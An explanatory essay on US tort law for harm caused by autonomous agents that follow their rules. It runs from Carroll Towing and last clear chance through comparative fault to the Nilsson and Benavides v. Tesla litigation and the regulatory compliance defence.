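# Rule compliance versus avoiding harm in the liability of autonomous agents

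## The question and the legal terms it needs

An autonomous agent is a machine or software system that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Self-driving cars are a familiar example, and AI agents, programs that book travel, write code or draft insurance claims on someone's behalf, are a newer one. When such an agent injures someone, the claim for compensation falls mostly under tort law, the rules on remedying wrongful injury. In the United States, state judges largely make these rules by deciding individual cases. Rule compliance means following a stated rule, and the difficulty arises when an agent complies with its rules and still injures someone.

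Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 30 miles an hour on a street with a limit of 35. A man steps off the kerb in the middle of the block, where the car has the right of way and he should wait. The car's sensors detect him while there is ample room to stop, and the road behind is empty. But the software treats right of way as permission to proceed, so the car holds its speed and hits him.

A human driver who did this could be found negligent. The California Legislature's *Vehicle Code section 21954* requires a pedestrian outside a crosswalk to yield to any vehicle close enough to be an immediate hazard, but it does not relieve the driver of the duty of due care. California judges can give jurors the Judicial Council of California's standard instructions, which apply the same principle. Under *CACI No. 701. Definition of Right-of-Way* (2023), a person with the right of way "must use reasonable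 care to avoid an accident", and under *707. Speed Limit (Veh. Code § 22352)* (2003), a driver may be negligent even at or below the limit. The New Mexico Supreme Court approved an instruction with the same content in *Right-of-way not absolute* (2025).

Liability is less clear when nobody is driving. The company that wrote the software supplied the rules the car followed, but was not at the scene. Should the people behind an autonomous system pay for an injury they could have foreseen if the system obeyed its rules but failed to avoid it? Most of the settled law concerns people, ships and ordinary cars, and how it extends to software is disputed.

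### Negligence

Negligence is failure to take the care a reasonable person would take, causing harm of a foreseeable kind. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists the elements that the injured person (the plaintiff) must prove: the defendant owed a duty, the defendant breached it, the plaintiff suffered an injury the law recognises, and the breach caused that injury. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the connection was direct enough to make it fair to hold the defendant responsible. This second requirement usually means that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury.

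Foreseeability also bears on breach. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law excerpted in H2O's *Breach of Duty*, courts look mainly at the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions against it.

Those factors come from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, in which Judge Learned Hand (1947) had to decide whether the owner of a sunken barge had also been careless. In January 1944 a tug crew in New York Harbor adjusted the lines of a row of moored barges, and the row broke adrift. A tanker's propeller holed one of them, the *Anna C*, which sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of a breakaway (P), the gravity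 of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B), with liability if B < P × L. In a crowded wartime harbour, the risk justified the burden of keeping someone aboard during working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand added that proper mooring did not always excuse an attendant's absence.

Some invented figures show how the formula works for a car. A pedestrian is waiting at the kerb. If the car holds its speed, the chance that he steps out and is hit is 1 in 100,000, and the collision would do $5 million of harm, so P × L is $50. Slowing down removes nearly all of that risk and delays the passengers by a few seconds, worth perhaps 50 cents, so the car should slow down. If he is strolling well back from the road and the chance is 1 in 100 million, P × L falls to 5 cents and the car may hold its speed. A human driver makes this judgement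 at each encounter, usually without knowing it, whereas a developer makes it once for a whole fleet. Over a million encounters like the first, holding speed would cause about ten collisions and $50 million of harm, while slowing down would cause $500,000 worth of delay.

Traffic rules affect the calculation because they change what a driver can expect of others. The Judicial Council of California quotes an appeal court's view that a driver who enters an intersection first may assume that the next driver will slow down and yield. A right of way therefore lowers P until there is evidence that the other person won't yield. Once the man in the example is in the lane and the sensors have detected him, P is close to 1 and B is the burden of braking.

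Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) argue in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* that some machine-learning systems behave in ways nobody could foresee in the legal sense, so victims may have no workable claim. They propose a compensation scheme funded partly by industry. Whether a harm is foreseeable depends largely on how narrowly it is described. A developer can predict that a car that does not brake for people in its path will hit someone, even without knowing whom or where. The objection looks stronger for a general-purpose AI agent whose users give it tasks the developer never imagined.

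### Three kinds of rule

"It followed the rules" can refer to a law governing conduct, a regulation on the product, or the developer's own specification, and the law does not treat compliance with all three the same way.

A traffic code is a law of conduct, meaning it governs how anyone on the road must behave. Breaking such a law can create a presumption of negligence under the doctrine of negligence per se. In California, *Evidence Code section 669* has a court presume a lack of due care if the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation, the violation caused the injury, the injury came from the sort of event the law was meant to prevent, and the victim belonged to the class the law was meant to protect. A driverless car with a lapsed registration has broken the law, but registration rules are not meant to prevent collisions, so the lapse would not help an injured pedestrian.

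Obeying a statute has no matching effect. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), jurors who find no violation must still decide whether the defendant was negligent. This asymmetry makes sense because legislatures forbid conduct that experience has shown to be dangerous, and courts borrow the prohibition as a minimum. No drafter could list every situation in which a careful person would do more. Some traffic laws include the general duty of care. California's basic speed law requires a speed that is reasonable for the traffic, weather and visibility, and under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 706. Basic Speed Law (Veh. Code, § 22350)* (2025), a driver who breaks it is negligent. A car programmed only to stay under the posted limit might therefore violate the traffic code.

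Product regulations apply to the manufacturer. A paper from Brookings, the Washington research institute, discusses the example of electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid and became mandatory for new light vehicles in the United States in 2011. A car can meet every equipment standard and still run someone over, because the standards mostly concern what the car has and can do, and much less what it does on a particular drive. Compliance can still count for more here than under a traffic code. A manufacturer may argue that meeting the regulation defeats or weakens a claim against it (the regulatory compliance defence), and a federal rule sometimes displaces state injury law altogether.

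The third kind is private rules, meaning the developer's specification and the operator's instructions. The leading statement on these is Justice Mitchell's opinion in *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway Co*. In the 1890s a man crossing a street in St. Paul, Minnesota, stepped into the path of a streetcar. At trial he put the company's operating rules in evidence to show what care it owed the public. Mitchell ruled that the trial judge should have excluded them, because a person cannot fix "the standard of his duty to others" by adopting private rules, which may require more than the law does, or less. If courts treated strict internal rules as an admission, cautious companies would be worse off than careless ones and would do better to write no rules.

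*Fonda* was about a company that allegedly broke its own rules, but the reasoning also applies to a company that follows them. A developer's specification cannot lower the developer's duty to strangers, for the same reason that the railway's rulebook could not raise the railway's. Mitchell allowed an exception where the injured person knew of the rule and had a right to rely on it. That could matter for developers who publish how their systems will behave, though it would more naturally help a victim who relied on the published rule than a developer who followed it.

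A narrower defence protects those who follow someone else's specification. In a case about the manufacturer Trail King, the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, described a jury instruction under which a company that builds to the buyer's design is not liable in negligence unless the defect was obvious. Whether the defence also covers claims that do not depend on carelessness is disputed. In 1995, plaintiffs before the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire argued that it does not. The defence might protect a contractor that builds an agent to a customer's specification, but not a developer that wrote the specification itself.

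Specifications also have gaps. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) notes that anticipating every scenario when instructing an AI agent would be impossibly costly, which leaves room for harmful side effects. An agent can then follow its instructions exactly and still cause damage that whoever wrote them would have ruled out had they foreseen it.

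### Permission and prohibition

In the opening example, right of way allowed the car to continue, but no traffic law stopped it from braking. When a rule permits a harmful act without requiring it, the agent can comply and still avoid the harm, so permission is a weak excuse.

In a variant of this case, a child runs out too close for braking to help, and the only way to miss her is to swerve across a solid centre line into an empty oncoming lane. The rule against crossing the line now forbids the act that would avoid the harm. In California, a driver who swerves can rebut the presumption of negligence by proving that they did what a prudent person "who desired to comply with the law" might reasonably have done in the circumstances. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 420. Negligence per se* traces this test to a 1958 decision. The test can excuse a driver who breaks the rule, but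 it does not settle whether a driver who keeps to the lane and hits the child is liable for obeying it.

The position is different again if the prohibition comes from the developer's specification. A company that programs a car never to cross a solid line, whatever is in front of it, has created the conflict itself. On the reasoning in *Fonda*, its private prohibition should carry no weight against the child's safety.

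### Strict liability and defective designs

Strict liability is liability regardless of how much care the defendant took. It applies to commercial sellers of defective products, so a plaintiff suing over a product may not need to prove carelessness. Some defects are manufacturing errors, where one unit departs from the design. Brookings gives the example of a single car that leaves the factory with prototype braking software by mistake. The car in the opening example had no such error, because every car in the fleet would have driven on, so the complaint must be about the design.

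The California Supreme Court set out how to judge a design in a case about a high-lift loader. Ray Barker was raising a load of lumber on sloping ground when it began to tip; he jumped clear and a falling piece struck him. The loader had no seat belt, no roll bar and no outriggers (arms that brace a machine against the ground). Justice Tobriner (1978), in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, gave plaintiffs two routes. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, which he called risk-benefit, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, taking into account:

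- how grave and how likely the danger is
- whether a safer design was feasible, and at what cost
- what drawbacks the safer design would bring.

This looks much like Hand's formula, and *Barker* differs from negligence mainly in who bears the burden of proof. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, and the jury may judge with hindsight. The manufacturer's reasonable care is no defence. Other states' rules favour plaintiffs less, and the 1998 Restatement on products ties design defects to foreseeable risks, which makes the claim more like negligence.

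Tobriner also saw that comparing a product with its plans cannot reveal a design defect, because the plans contain the same flaw. He wanted to prevent a jury told only to look for a "defective design" from concluding that a product matching its intended design could never be defective. This weakens a developer's defence that the software ran as specified. The pedestrian's lawyer would argue that the specification is the defect, and that a version which brakes for people in the road was feasible and cheap.

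*Barker* applies less clearly to an AI agent that exists only as software. Gabison and Xian observe that software has features of both a product and a service, and that harm from services usually leads to a negligence inquiry. They think agents become more like services as their autonomy grows. If an agent is treated as a service, the injured person would again have to prove a lack of care.

### Who the defendant is

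A machine cannot be made to pay damages because it is not a legal person, although a few scholars have proposed making it one, with compulsory insurance. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still contest causation and foreseeability, or argue that others were at fault.

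That leaves several candidates, and a plaintiff will often sue more than one.

- The developer wrote the software and chose how it behaves. It faces claims in negligence and, if the software counts as a product or part of one, for design defect.
- The manufacturer sold the finished machine. Strict liability runs along the whole chain of distribution, so a carmaker can answer for a defect in software it bought in.
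- The operator runs the system day to day, as a robotaxi company does. Employers answer for torts their employees commit at work, and Gabison and Xian explore treating those who deploy AI agents in a similar way, along with claims for carelessly selecting or supervising the agent.
- The owner may be liable simply for letting someone else use the vehicle, a ground that has its own entry in the Judicial Council of California's *Motor Vehicles and Highway Safety* instructions.
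- The user set the task or sat behind the wheel, and may have had a duty to watch.

The user's exposure to liability depends on how much of the driving the machine does. The standard scale of driving automation, from the engineering body SAE International, runs from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the human is still driving and "must constantly supervise" (PAVE, *Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). At Level 4, the system is fully responsible for driving within a limited service area and needs no human driver, according to *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety agency NHTSA.

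If the car in the example had been at Level 2, the person in the driver's seat should have braked and would be an obvious defendant, perhaps along with the manufacturer. At Level 4 there may be nobody in that seat, and SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) includes avoiding crashes among the system's functions. The pedestrian's claim would then be against the companies. Two doctrines address how his own carelessness affects what he can recover. Last clear chance let a careless victim recover in full from whoever had the final opportunity to avoid the harm, while comparative fault divides the damages according to each party's percentage of the fault.

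## Last clear chance: from Davies v. Mann to Benavides v. Tesla

The pedestrian in the opening example was also careless because he stepped into traffic in the middle of a block. In nineteenth-century England and most American states, that carelessness alone could have defeated his claim.

The rule comes from *Butterfield v. Forrester*, which England's Court of King's Bench decided in 1809. Forrester was repairing his house and had put a pole across part of the road beside it. One August evening, Butterfield left a public house, rode hard down the street, hit the pole and fell, although there was still enough light to see it from 100 yards away. Forrester had no right to block the highway, but the jury found for him and Lord Ellenborough let the verdict stand. One person's fault, he said, "will not dispense with another's using ordinary care for himself". Later courts built this into the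 defence of contributory negligence, under which a victim whose own carelessness helped to cause the injury recovered nothing, even if the defendant had been far more careless.

*Davies v. Mann* softened the rule in 1842. Davies had fettered the front feet of his donkey and left it to graze beside a public road. Mann's wagon, drawn by three horses, came down a slight slope at what a witness called a "smartish pace" and ran the donkey over. The driver was some distance behind the horses. The jury awarded Davies 40 shillings, and the Court of Exchequer upheld the award. Baron Parke reasoned that even if the donkey had no business being on the road, Mann had to travel at a pace likely to prevent mischief, because otherwise a driver could justify running over a man asleep on the highway.

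The two cases differ mostly in timing. Butterfield was careless right up to the collision, when Forrester could do nothing to help him. Davies's carelessness was over before the wagon appeared, and the driver could still have slowed down or steered round the donkey, which could not move. American courts developed this into the doctrine of last clear chance, which lets such a victim recover in full. A defendant in Mann's position cannot escape liability by showing that he had a right to use the road and the victim did not.

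### What the defendant had to know

The Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's 1965 summary of the law, has separate rules for helpless and inattentive victims. Section 479 covers a plaintiff who has carelessly got into danger and can no longer escape, such as a man whose foot is stuck in a tram rail. He recovers if the defendant carelessly missed a chance to avoid hitting him, even if the defendant did not notice his situation but would have by keeping a proper lookout.

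Section 480 covers a plaintiff who could still escape by paying attention, such as a man crossing the road with his eyes on his phone. The plaintiff recovers only if the defendant actually knew of his situation, had reason to realise he was inattentive, and then carelessly failed to avoid him. A driver who should have seen the man but was also looking at a phone is not liable under this rule. Either could have prevented the accident up to the last moment by looking up, so neither had the later chance.

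Both sections were written for human drivers, and their requirement of knowledge is hard to apply to a machine. In the opening example, the car's sensors detected the man while there was room to stop. If a court treats detection as knowledge and attributes it to the company, an inattentive pedestrian can use the car's own log to satisfy the first part of section 480. He can never satisfy it against a driverless car if knowledge requires a human mind. The first reading seems better, because the purpose of requiring knowledge is to identify a defendant who had the information needed to act, and the software had it. But the second part of the test, reason to realise that the victim is inattentive, depends on predicting that he will stay in the car's path, not just on detecting him.

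Both sections also require the defendant to have a "then existing opportunity" to avoid the harm, which is usually taken to exclude a driver who sees the victim but cannot stop because of bad brakes. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Canada, took the opposite view in *British Columbia Electric Railway v. Loach* (1916), where a tram with defective brakes hit a cart on a level crossing. It held that the company could not escape liability by having disabled itself in advance. *Loach* is the more useful precedent for a victim of software, because a developer decides long before any encounter what the machine will be able to do. Uber, for example, had disabled automatic braking on the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

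### Comparative fault

Last clear chance let a negligent plaintiff recover in full instead of recovering nothing, so the plaintiff's whole loss still fell on one party. Admiralty courts had long divided losses between careless ships, so the owner of the *Anna C* bore part of the cost of its sinking. In *Li v. Yellow Cab Co* (1975), the California Supreme Court adopted the same approach for ordinary accidents. Nga Li had turned left across three lanes of oncoming traffic in Los Angeles to reach a service station. A taxi came over the crest of a hill at an unsafe speed, went through a yellow light and hit the back of her car. The trial judge found both drivers negligent, so Li recovered nothing.

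The Supreme Court replaced contributory negligence with "pure" comparative fault, which lets victims recover something however large their share of the blame. At the same time, it abolished last clear chance as a separate doctrine. Courts had needed the doctrine to relieve the harshness of contributory negligence, and without that rule, full recovery for a careless victim would be a windfall.

Most states now use comparative fault, but the majority of them bar recovery when the victim's share of the fault is too high. Under a 50% bar, a victim who is 50% or more at fault recovers nothing, while a 51% bar applies only to a victim who is more than 50% at fault. The two rules differ only when the jury assigns the victim exactly half the blame.

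Suppose a pedestrian suffers $1 million of loss, and the jury finds the pedestrian 60% at fault and the defendant 40%.

| Rule | What decides the claim | Pedestrian recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | The pedestrian was careless | $0 |
| Contributory negligence with last clear chance | The defendant carelessly missed the final opportunity | $1,000,000 |
| Pure comparative fault | The pedestrian bears 60% of the loss | $400,000 |
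| Comparative fault with a 50% bar | The pedestrian's share is 50% or more | $0 |
| Comparative fault with a 51% bar | The pedestrian's share is more than 50% | $0 |

The full doctrine survives in the few places that still have contributory negligence: Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and, for some claims, the District of Columbia. Their versions differ. Maryland courts look for a fresh opportunity to avoid the harm, one that arose after both sides had been careless. Virginia's Supreme Court distinguished helpless from inattentive plaintiffs in 1955, much as the Restatement later did.

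Elsewhere, jurors consider a missed chance among other facts when they divide the blame. Under the Restatement (Third) on apportionment, they look at each person's awareness of the risk and how strongly each person's conduct was connected with the harm. Both factors weigh against a defendant who saw the victim in good time. If such evidence persuades the jury in the example to put 55% of the fault on the defendant instead of 40%, the pedestrian, now 45% at fault, recovers $550,000 under all three comparative rules. The evidence adds $150,000 to the recovery under pure comparative fault and the whole $550,000 under either bar, so lawyers in states with a bar have good reason to fight over who could have stopped.

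### The car that is always watching

Human drivers often miss their last chance to avoid a crash because they are looking elsewhere. An automated car's sensors constantly monitor every direction, and the car records what they detect. In 2020 Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, predicted that this would expose manufacturers to claims over crashes that their vehicles did not start. In almost any collision, a plaintiff can argue that the vehicle should have detected the danger and avoided it. Total accidents may fall while the manufacturers' share of the liability, and perhaps even the total amount they owe, rises.

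Marchant and Lindor (2012) had already made part of this case in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*. They cited a federal survey of 5,471 crashes that attributed 5,096 primarily to the driver and only 130 to vehicle problems. They reasoned that without a driver, most of the remaining crashes will look like failures of the vehicle. The 2020 article extends the argument to crashes where someone else broke the traffic rules. The rule-breaker will bear at least some of the responsibility, but the manufacturer may have to share it.

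Marchant and Bazzi frame the claim as one for design defect. It resembles last clear chance in that the plaintiff accepts that someone else created the danger and points to what the defendant could still have done. In most states, the plaintiff would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the accident. Several features of litigation make this easier than it sounds:

- An expert who knows exactly how the accident happened can nearly always suggest some change that would have prevented it, and can search the car's data for clues.
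- The change may be only a few lines of code, with almost no cost per vehicle. A manufacturer that left out a $200 part can at least point to the $200.
- Courts tend to compare designs on the type of accident in the case. General Motors argued that its pickup trucks, which had fuel tanks mounted on the side, were as safe overall as trucks with the tank at the rear. Juries looked mostly at side impacts, and one awarded $101 million in punitive damages.
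- Courts have refused to let manufacturers compare their products with a different category of product. Honda could not defend its all-terrain vehicles by citing the dangers of snowmobiles and motorcycles. A self-driving car might therefore have to match other self-driving cars, even if it is much safer than a human driver.

Marchant and Bazzi also compare these claims with crashworthiness claims, in which a manufacturer is liable for injuries that a better-designed car would have prevented, even though the car did not cause the crash. They cite *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), in which a federal appeals court reasoned that collisions are foreseeable and statistically inevitable, so manufacturers must take reasonable care to protect people when they happen. The same reasoning applies to careless pedestrians and drivers who run red lights, because a developer knows that its cars will encounter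 them.

The comparison does not support equal liability, though. In a crashworthiness case, the manufacturer generally pays only for the additional injury caused by the poor design, such as burns from a ruptured tank but not a broken leg that would have happened in any car. If the complaint is that the car should have avoided the collision, the manufacturer may be liable for the whole injury, and any reduction has to come from comparative fault.

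The plaintiff's argument is weakest where it moves from "the car could have avoided this" to "the car had a reasonable opportunity to avoid this". Under section 479, the defendant had to use the opportunity with reasonable care and competence; last clear chance never required a defendant to do everything physically possible. Applying this standard to an automated car means asking what its sensors showed before the crash, how that differed from the thousands of similar scenes in which nothing happens, and whether the car could have manoeuvred without endangering someone else. A car that detected a man in its lane well in advance, with an empty road behind it, had a reasonable opportunity, but a car beside a cyclist who swerved half a second before impact may not have had one, even if it recorded the whole event.

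The few lines of code need the same scrutiny, because they take little effort to write but will run in every car on every trip. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new rule makes cars brake harder when a motorcycle comes close alongside. It prevents one collision in every 10 million encounters, and each collision does $500,000 of harm, so the benefit is 5 cents per encounter. It also causes needless hard braking once in 10,000 encounters, and one time in 500 the car behind runs into the back, doing $400,000 of harm. That costs 8 cents per encounter. The rule would have saved the motorcyclist whose crash is before the court, but it would make the roads more dangerous overall. In Hand's terms, the burden B includes the accidents that a precaution causes, which a jury will miss if it hears only about the motorcyclist's crash.

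Marchant and Bazzi note that before a sale, a manufacturer must choose among an almost unlimited number of possible safety improvements, while after an accident everyone focuses on the one that would have mattered. They expect hindsight to sway juries. Experiments with judges and lay people can test the psychological part of this claim. The law gives some protection against hindsight, since a plaintiff generally cannot rely on safety features developed after the car was designed. Cost is another limit, because analysing a car's data is so expensive that lawyers would do it mainly for deaths and serious injuries.

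A footnote in their article is more worrying for a developer whose defence is that the software followed its rules. They think it may be cheaper for a plaintiff to prove from the car's behaviour that the specification was bad than to prove that the code departed from a good one. The victim's lawyer doesn't need to understand a neural network to show that the car always proceeds when it has right of way.

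### Nilsson v. General Motors

An early lawsuit shows how such a claim can arise when the car's role in the crash is doubtful. On 7 December 2017 a Chevrolet Bolt operated by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, was travelling in autonomous mode in San Francisco with a human driver on board. It began to move into the lane on its left, then returned to the centre lane. Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist coming up from behind and straddling two lanes, collided with it despite the driver's attempt to steer away. The police blamed only Nilsson in their report.

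He sued anyway, and the parties settled in 2018 on undisclosed terms that his lawyer said satisfied him. Marchant and Bazzi doubt that a lawyer would have taken the case if a human had been driving an ordinary car. They wonder whether General Motors feared the publicity, or a jury's reaction to an exotic technology.

The settlement does not show whether the Bolt had a reasonable opportunity to avoid Nilsson. Companies settle weak claims when a trial would cost more, and a police report does not decide civil liability. Nilsson's claim had some basis, because a car that starts to leave its lane changes what a rider behind can expect, and a car that comes back needs to check that the space is still empty. The Bolt's sensor data might have shown whether the motorcycle was already there when the car turned back, and for how long. If Nilsson had appeared too late for the car to respond, General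 Motors would not have been liable just because the car could see him. If he was alongside before the car began to return, his own bad riding should have reduced his damages under California's pure comparative fault rule but not defeated his claim.

### Benavides v. Tesla: the crash

*Benavides v. Tesla* reached a jury. The case concerned a Tesla Model S running Autopilot, a Level 2 system, so jurors could place much of the blame on the human driver.

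The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts that were largely undisputed before trial. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, on a dark two-lane road. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 miles an hour there, but he overrode it by pressing the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran the stop sign at a T-junction where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

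The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut off with a visual alert. More than a minute earlier, the car had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. According to the court, the car then kept steering while he pressed the accelerator, "as designed".

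McGee had the better chance to prevent the crash. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, which is about 11 seconds at that speed. He knew stopping at signs was his job. The court listed as undisputed that he was in a better position than Tesla to avoid the collision in the last five seconds. Tesla would have won if liability belonged entirely to whoever had the last clear chance. But the doctrine was a way for careless victims to overcome their own negligence, and Benavides Leon and Angulo had merely been standing by a parked car. They could recover from anyone whose fault was a legal cause of their injuries, and an injury can have more than one legal cause.

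### The case against Tesla and its defence

According to Tesla's post-trial motion (2025), the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective in three ways: it let McGee use the system on a road it was not meant for, it did not make him pay enough attention, and its emergency braking responded only to objects in the car's lane. They also claimed that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings.

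The first two complaints concern decisions that Tesla made long before the crash. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver, but Tesla let drivers engage it on county roads. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which disabled Autopilot after repeated inattention. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive. He had already received one strikeout on the fatal trip. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, and the judge let the jury hear that opinion.

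Tesla replied that the sole cause was McGee, who was speeding, overriding the cruise control and not looking at the road. The company said the car met or exceeded industry standards and carried extensive warnings, and that no vehicle in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It also argued that the plaintiffs' experts were speculating about causation. The experts had conceded before trial that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers have also run the same stop sign without it. Tesla said that imposing liability because a few reckless drivers misuse safety features would discourage companies from introducing features that help most drivers.

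Of the three theories, the emergency-braking theory comes closest to arguing that a machine should have used its last chance, but it also looks like the weakest. The plaintiffs' expert had never firmly concluded that the brakes should have activated, and the parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled them. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla's appeal, adds that braking for objects outside the lane would have produced more false alarms and possibly rear-end collisions. The brief is partisan, but the trade-off is real and is the same as in the motorcycle example above.

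The same objection has less force against the other two theories. Tesla knew which roads the system was not intended for, because it had listed them in the manual, and the car recorded McGee's repeated inattention. Refusing to engage on a county road, or locking him out for the rest of the trip, would not have required a split-second judgement about a parked car, and Tesla had months to act. Causation is the difficult question, because McGee might have driven just as badly without Autopilot, or he might have left the phone on the floor, knowing that nothing else was steering.

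A warning during the last few seconds is an intermediate case. The manual described the collision-warning system as monitoring up to 525 feet ahead, a distance a car covers in nearly six seconds at 62 miles an hour. An alert at that distance could have given an attentive driver time to stop. McGee was looking for his phone with his foot on the accelerator, but loud alarms are meant for distracted drivers. A false alarm also does less harm than sudden braking for no reason.

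### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Citing the verdict form, Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) reports awards of $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million to Angulo, or $129 million in compensation. The rest of the calculation is:

- Tesla's share of the compensation is 33% of $129 million, or about $42.6 million.
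- The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish, against Tesla alone.
- The total is about $242.6 million, which court filings and news reports round to $243 million.

In its motion, Tesla gives a slightly lower compensatory figure, $42.3 million, but also refers to a $243 million judgment. McGee had settled a separate claim with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. His 67% share came to about $86.4 million, which Tesla did not have to pay.

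If McGee had been the one injured and suing, his share of the fault would have barred him from recovering anything in most states, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out. Florida had pure comparative fault when the crash happened, but in 2023 it barred recovery by plaintiffs more than 50% at fault. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves, so if juries divided the fault the same way in those cases, Tesla would often pay nothing. But a car with no human driver would have nobody in McGee's position to take two-thirds of the blame, a point Hanson Bridgett makes about driverless trucks.

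The compensatory damages are better evidence than the punitive damages of how the jury judged the car's failure to brake. To award punitive damages, the jury had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. It had heard about Tesla's handling of the crash data and about its marketing, including a commercial that said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Tesla blamed this evidence for the result. Most of the $243 million may therefore reflect how jurors judged Tesla's conduct as a company rather than the failure to brake.

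In August 2025, Tesla asked the trial court to set the verdict aside, order a new trial or reduce the damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Georgia and Alabama filed a brief supporting Tesla in that court, the federal appeals court for those states, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They want judgment for Tesla or a new trial, or failing that, a smaller punitive award.

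The size of the punitive award depends partly on a Florida cap of three times compensatory damages. Tesla applies the cap to its own share of the compensatory damages, which gives about $128 million in punitive damages and a total of roughly $170 million. The plaintiffs relied on a pre-trial agreement that they read as using a multiple of all the compensatory damages, as Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reported after the verdict. Three times $129 million is $387 million, so on that reading the $200 million punitive award stands. Tesla's main argument is that Florida law allows no punitive damages here, because a state appeals court rejected them in 2025 on what Tesla calls a materially identical record.

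The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page tracking the case, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, with its latest entry on 9 July. Tesla has settled another Autopilot suit before a jury heard it, over the death of a driver whose Model S hit a fire truck in California in 2023. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that the terms are confidential.

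## Is obeying the regulations a defence? From The T.J. Hooper to Geier v. Honda

Tesla argued in *Benavides* that its car met or exceeded industry standards. A tugboat company had tried a similar defence almost a century earlier. In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing barges of coal from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale off the New Jersey coast. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and the master of another tow had taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater after learning of the coming weather. The masters of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* did not hear the forecasts because the radios they had brought themselves did not work and the tugs' owner had not supplied any.

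In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held tugs at fault for lacking working radio receivers, even though their owner had followed common practice. Only one towing line routinely supplied receivers. Judge Hand, writing 15 years before *Carroll Towing*, noted that a receiver was cheap and fairly reliable and gave the barges they towed a great deal of protection. He reasoned that common practice is usually prudent, but that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

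Congress had legislated about ships' radios too, but the statute covered transmitters for calling for help, not receivers for hearing forecasts. Hand thought it had no bearing on the case. Similarly, a car manufacturer's compliance with a federal standard about one danger is little evidence of how well it dealt with another.

### Compliance as evidence

Courts treat compliance with a regulation much as Hand treated compliance with custom, even though a trade sets its own customs and a legislature or regulator is at least nominally independent of the companies it regulates. Under section 288C of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person who complies with a statute or regulation can still be found negligent if a reasonable person would have taken additional precautions. A railway that sounds the legally required whistle at every crossing may still be negligent if it has no gate where drivers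 cannot see the track.

The Restatement (Third) keeps this rule for negligence. Section 16(a) of its volume on physical and emotional harm treats compliance as evidence of due care but not proof of it. Section 16(b) covers precautions that would themselves break the law.

Under section 4 of the 1998 Restatement, a product that breaches a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses, but a product that complies may still be defective, although the jury should consider its compliance. According to the commentary, a judge may occasionally rule that a product is not defective because it complies. This is most appropriate when the regulation is recent, addresses the exact design issue in the case, and resulted from a thorough, fair and expert process.

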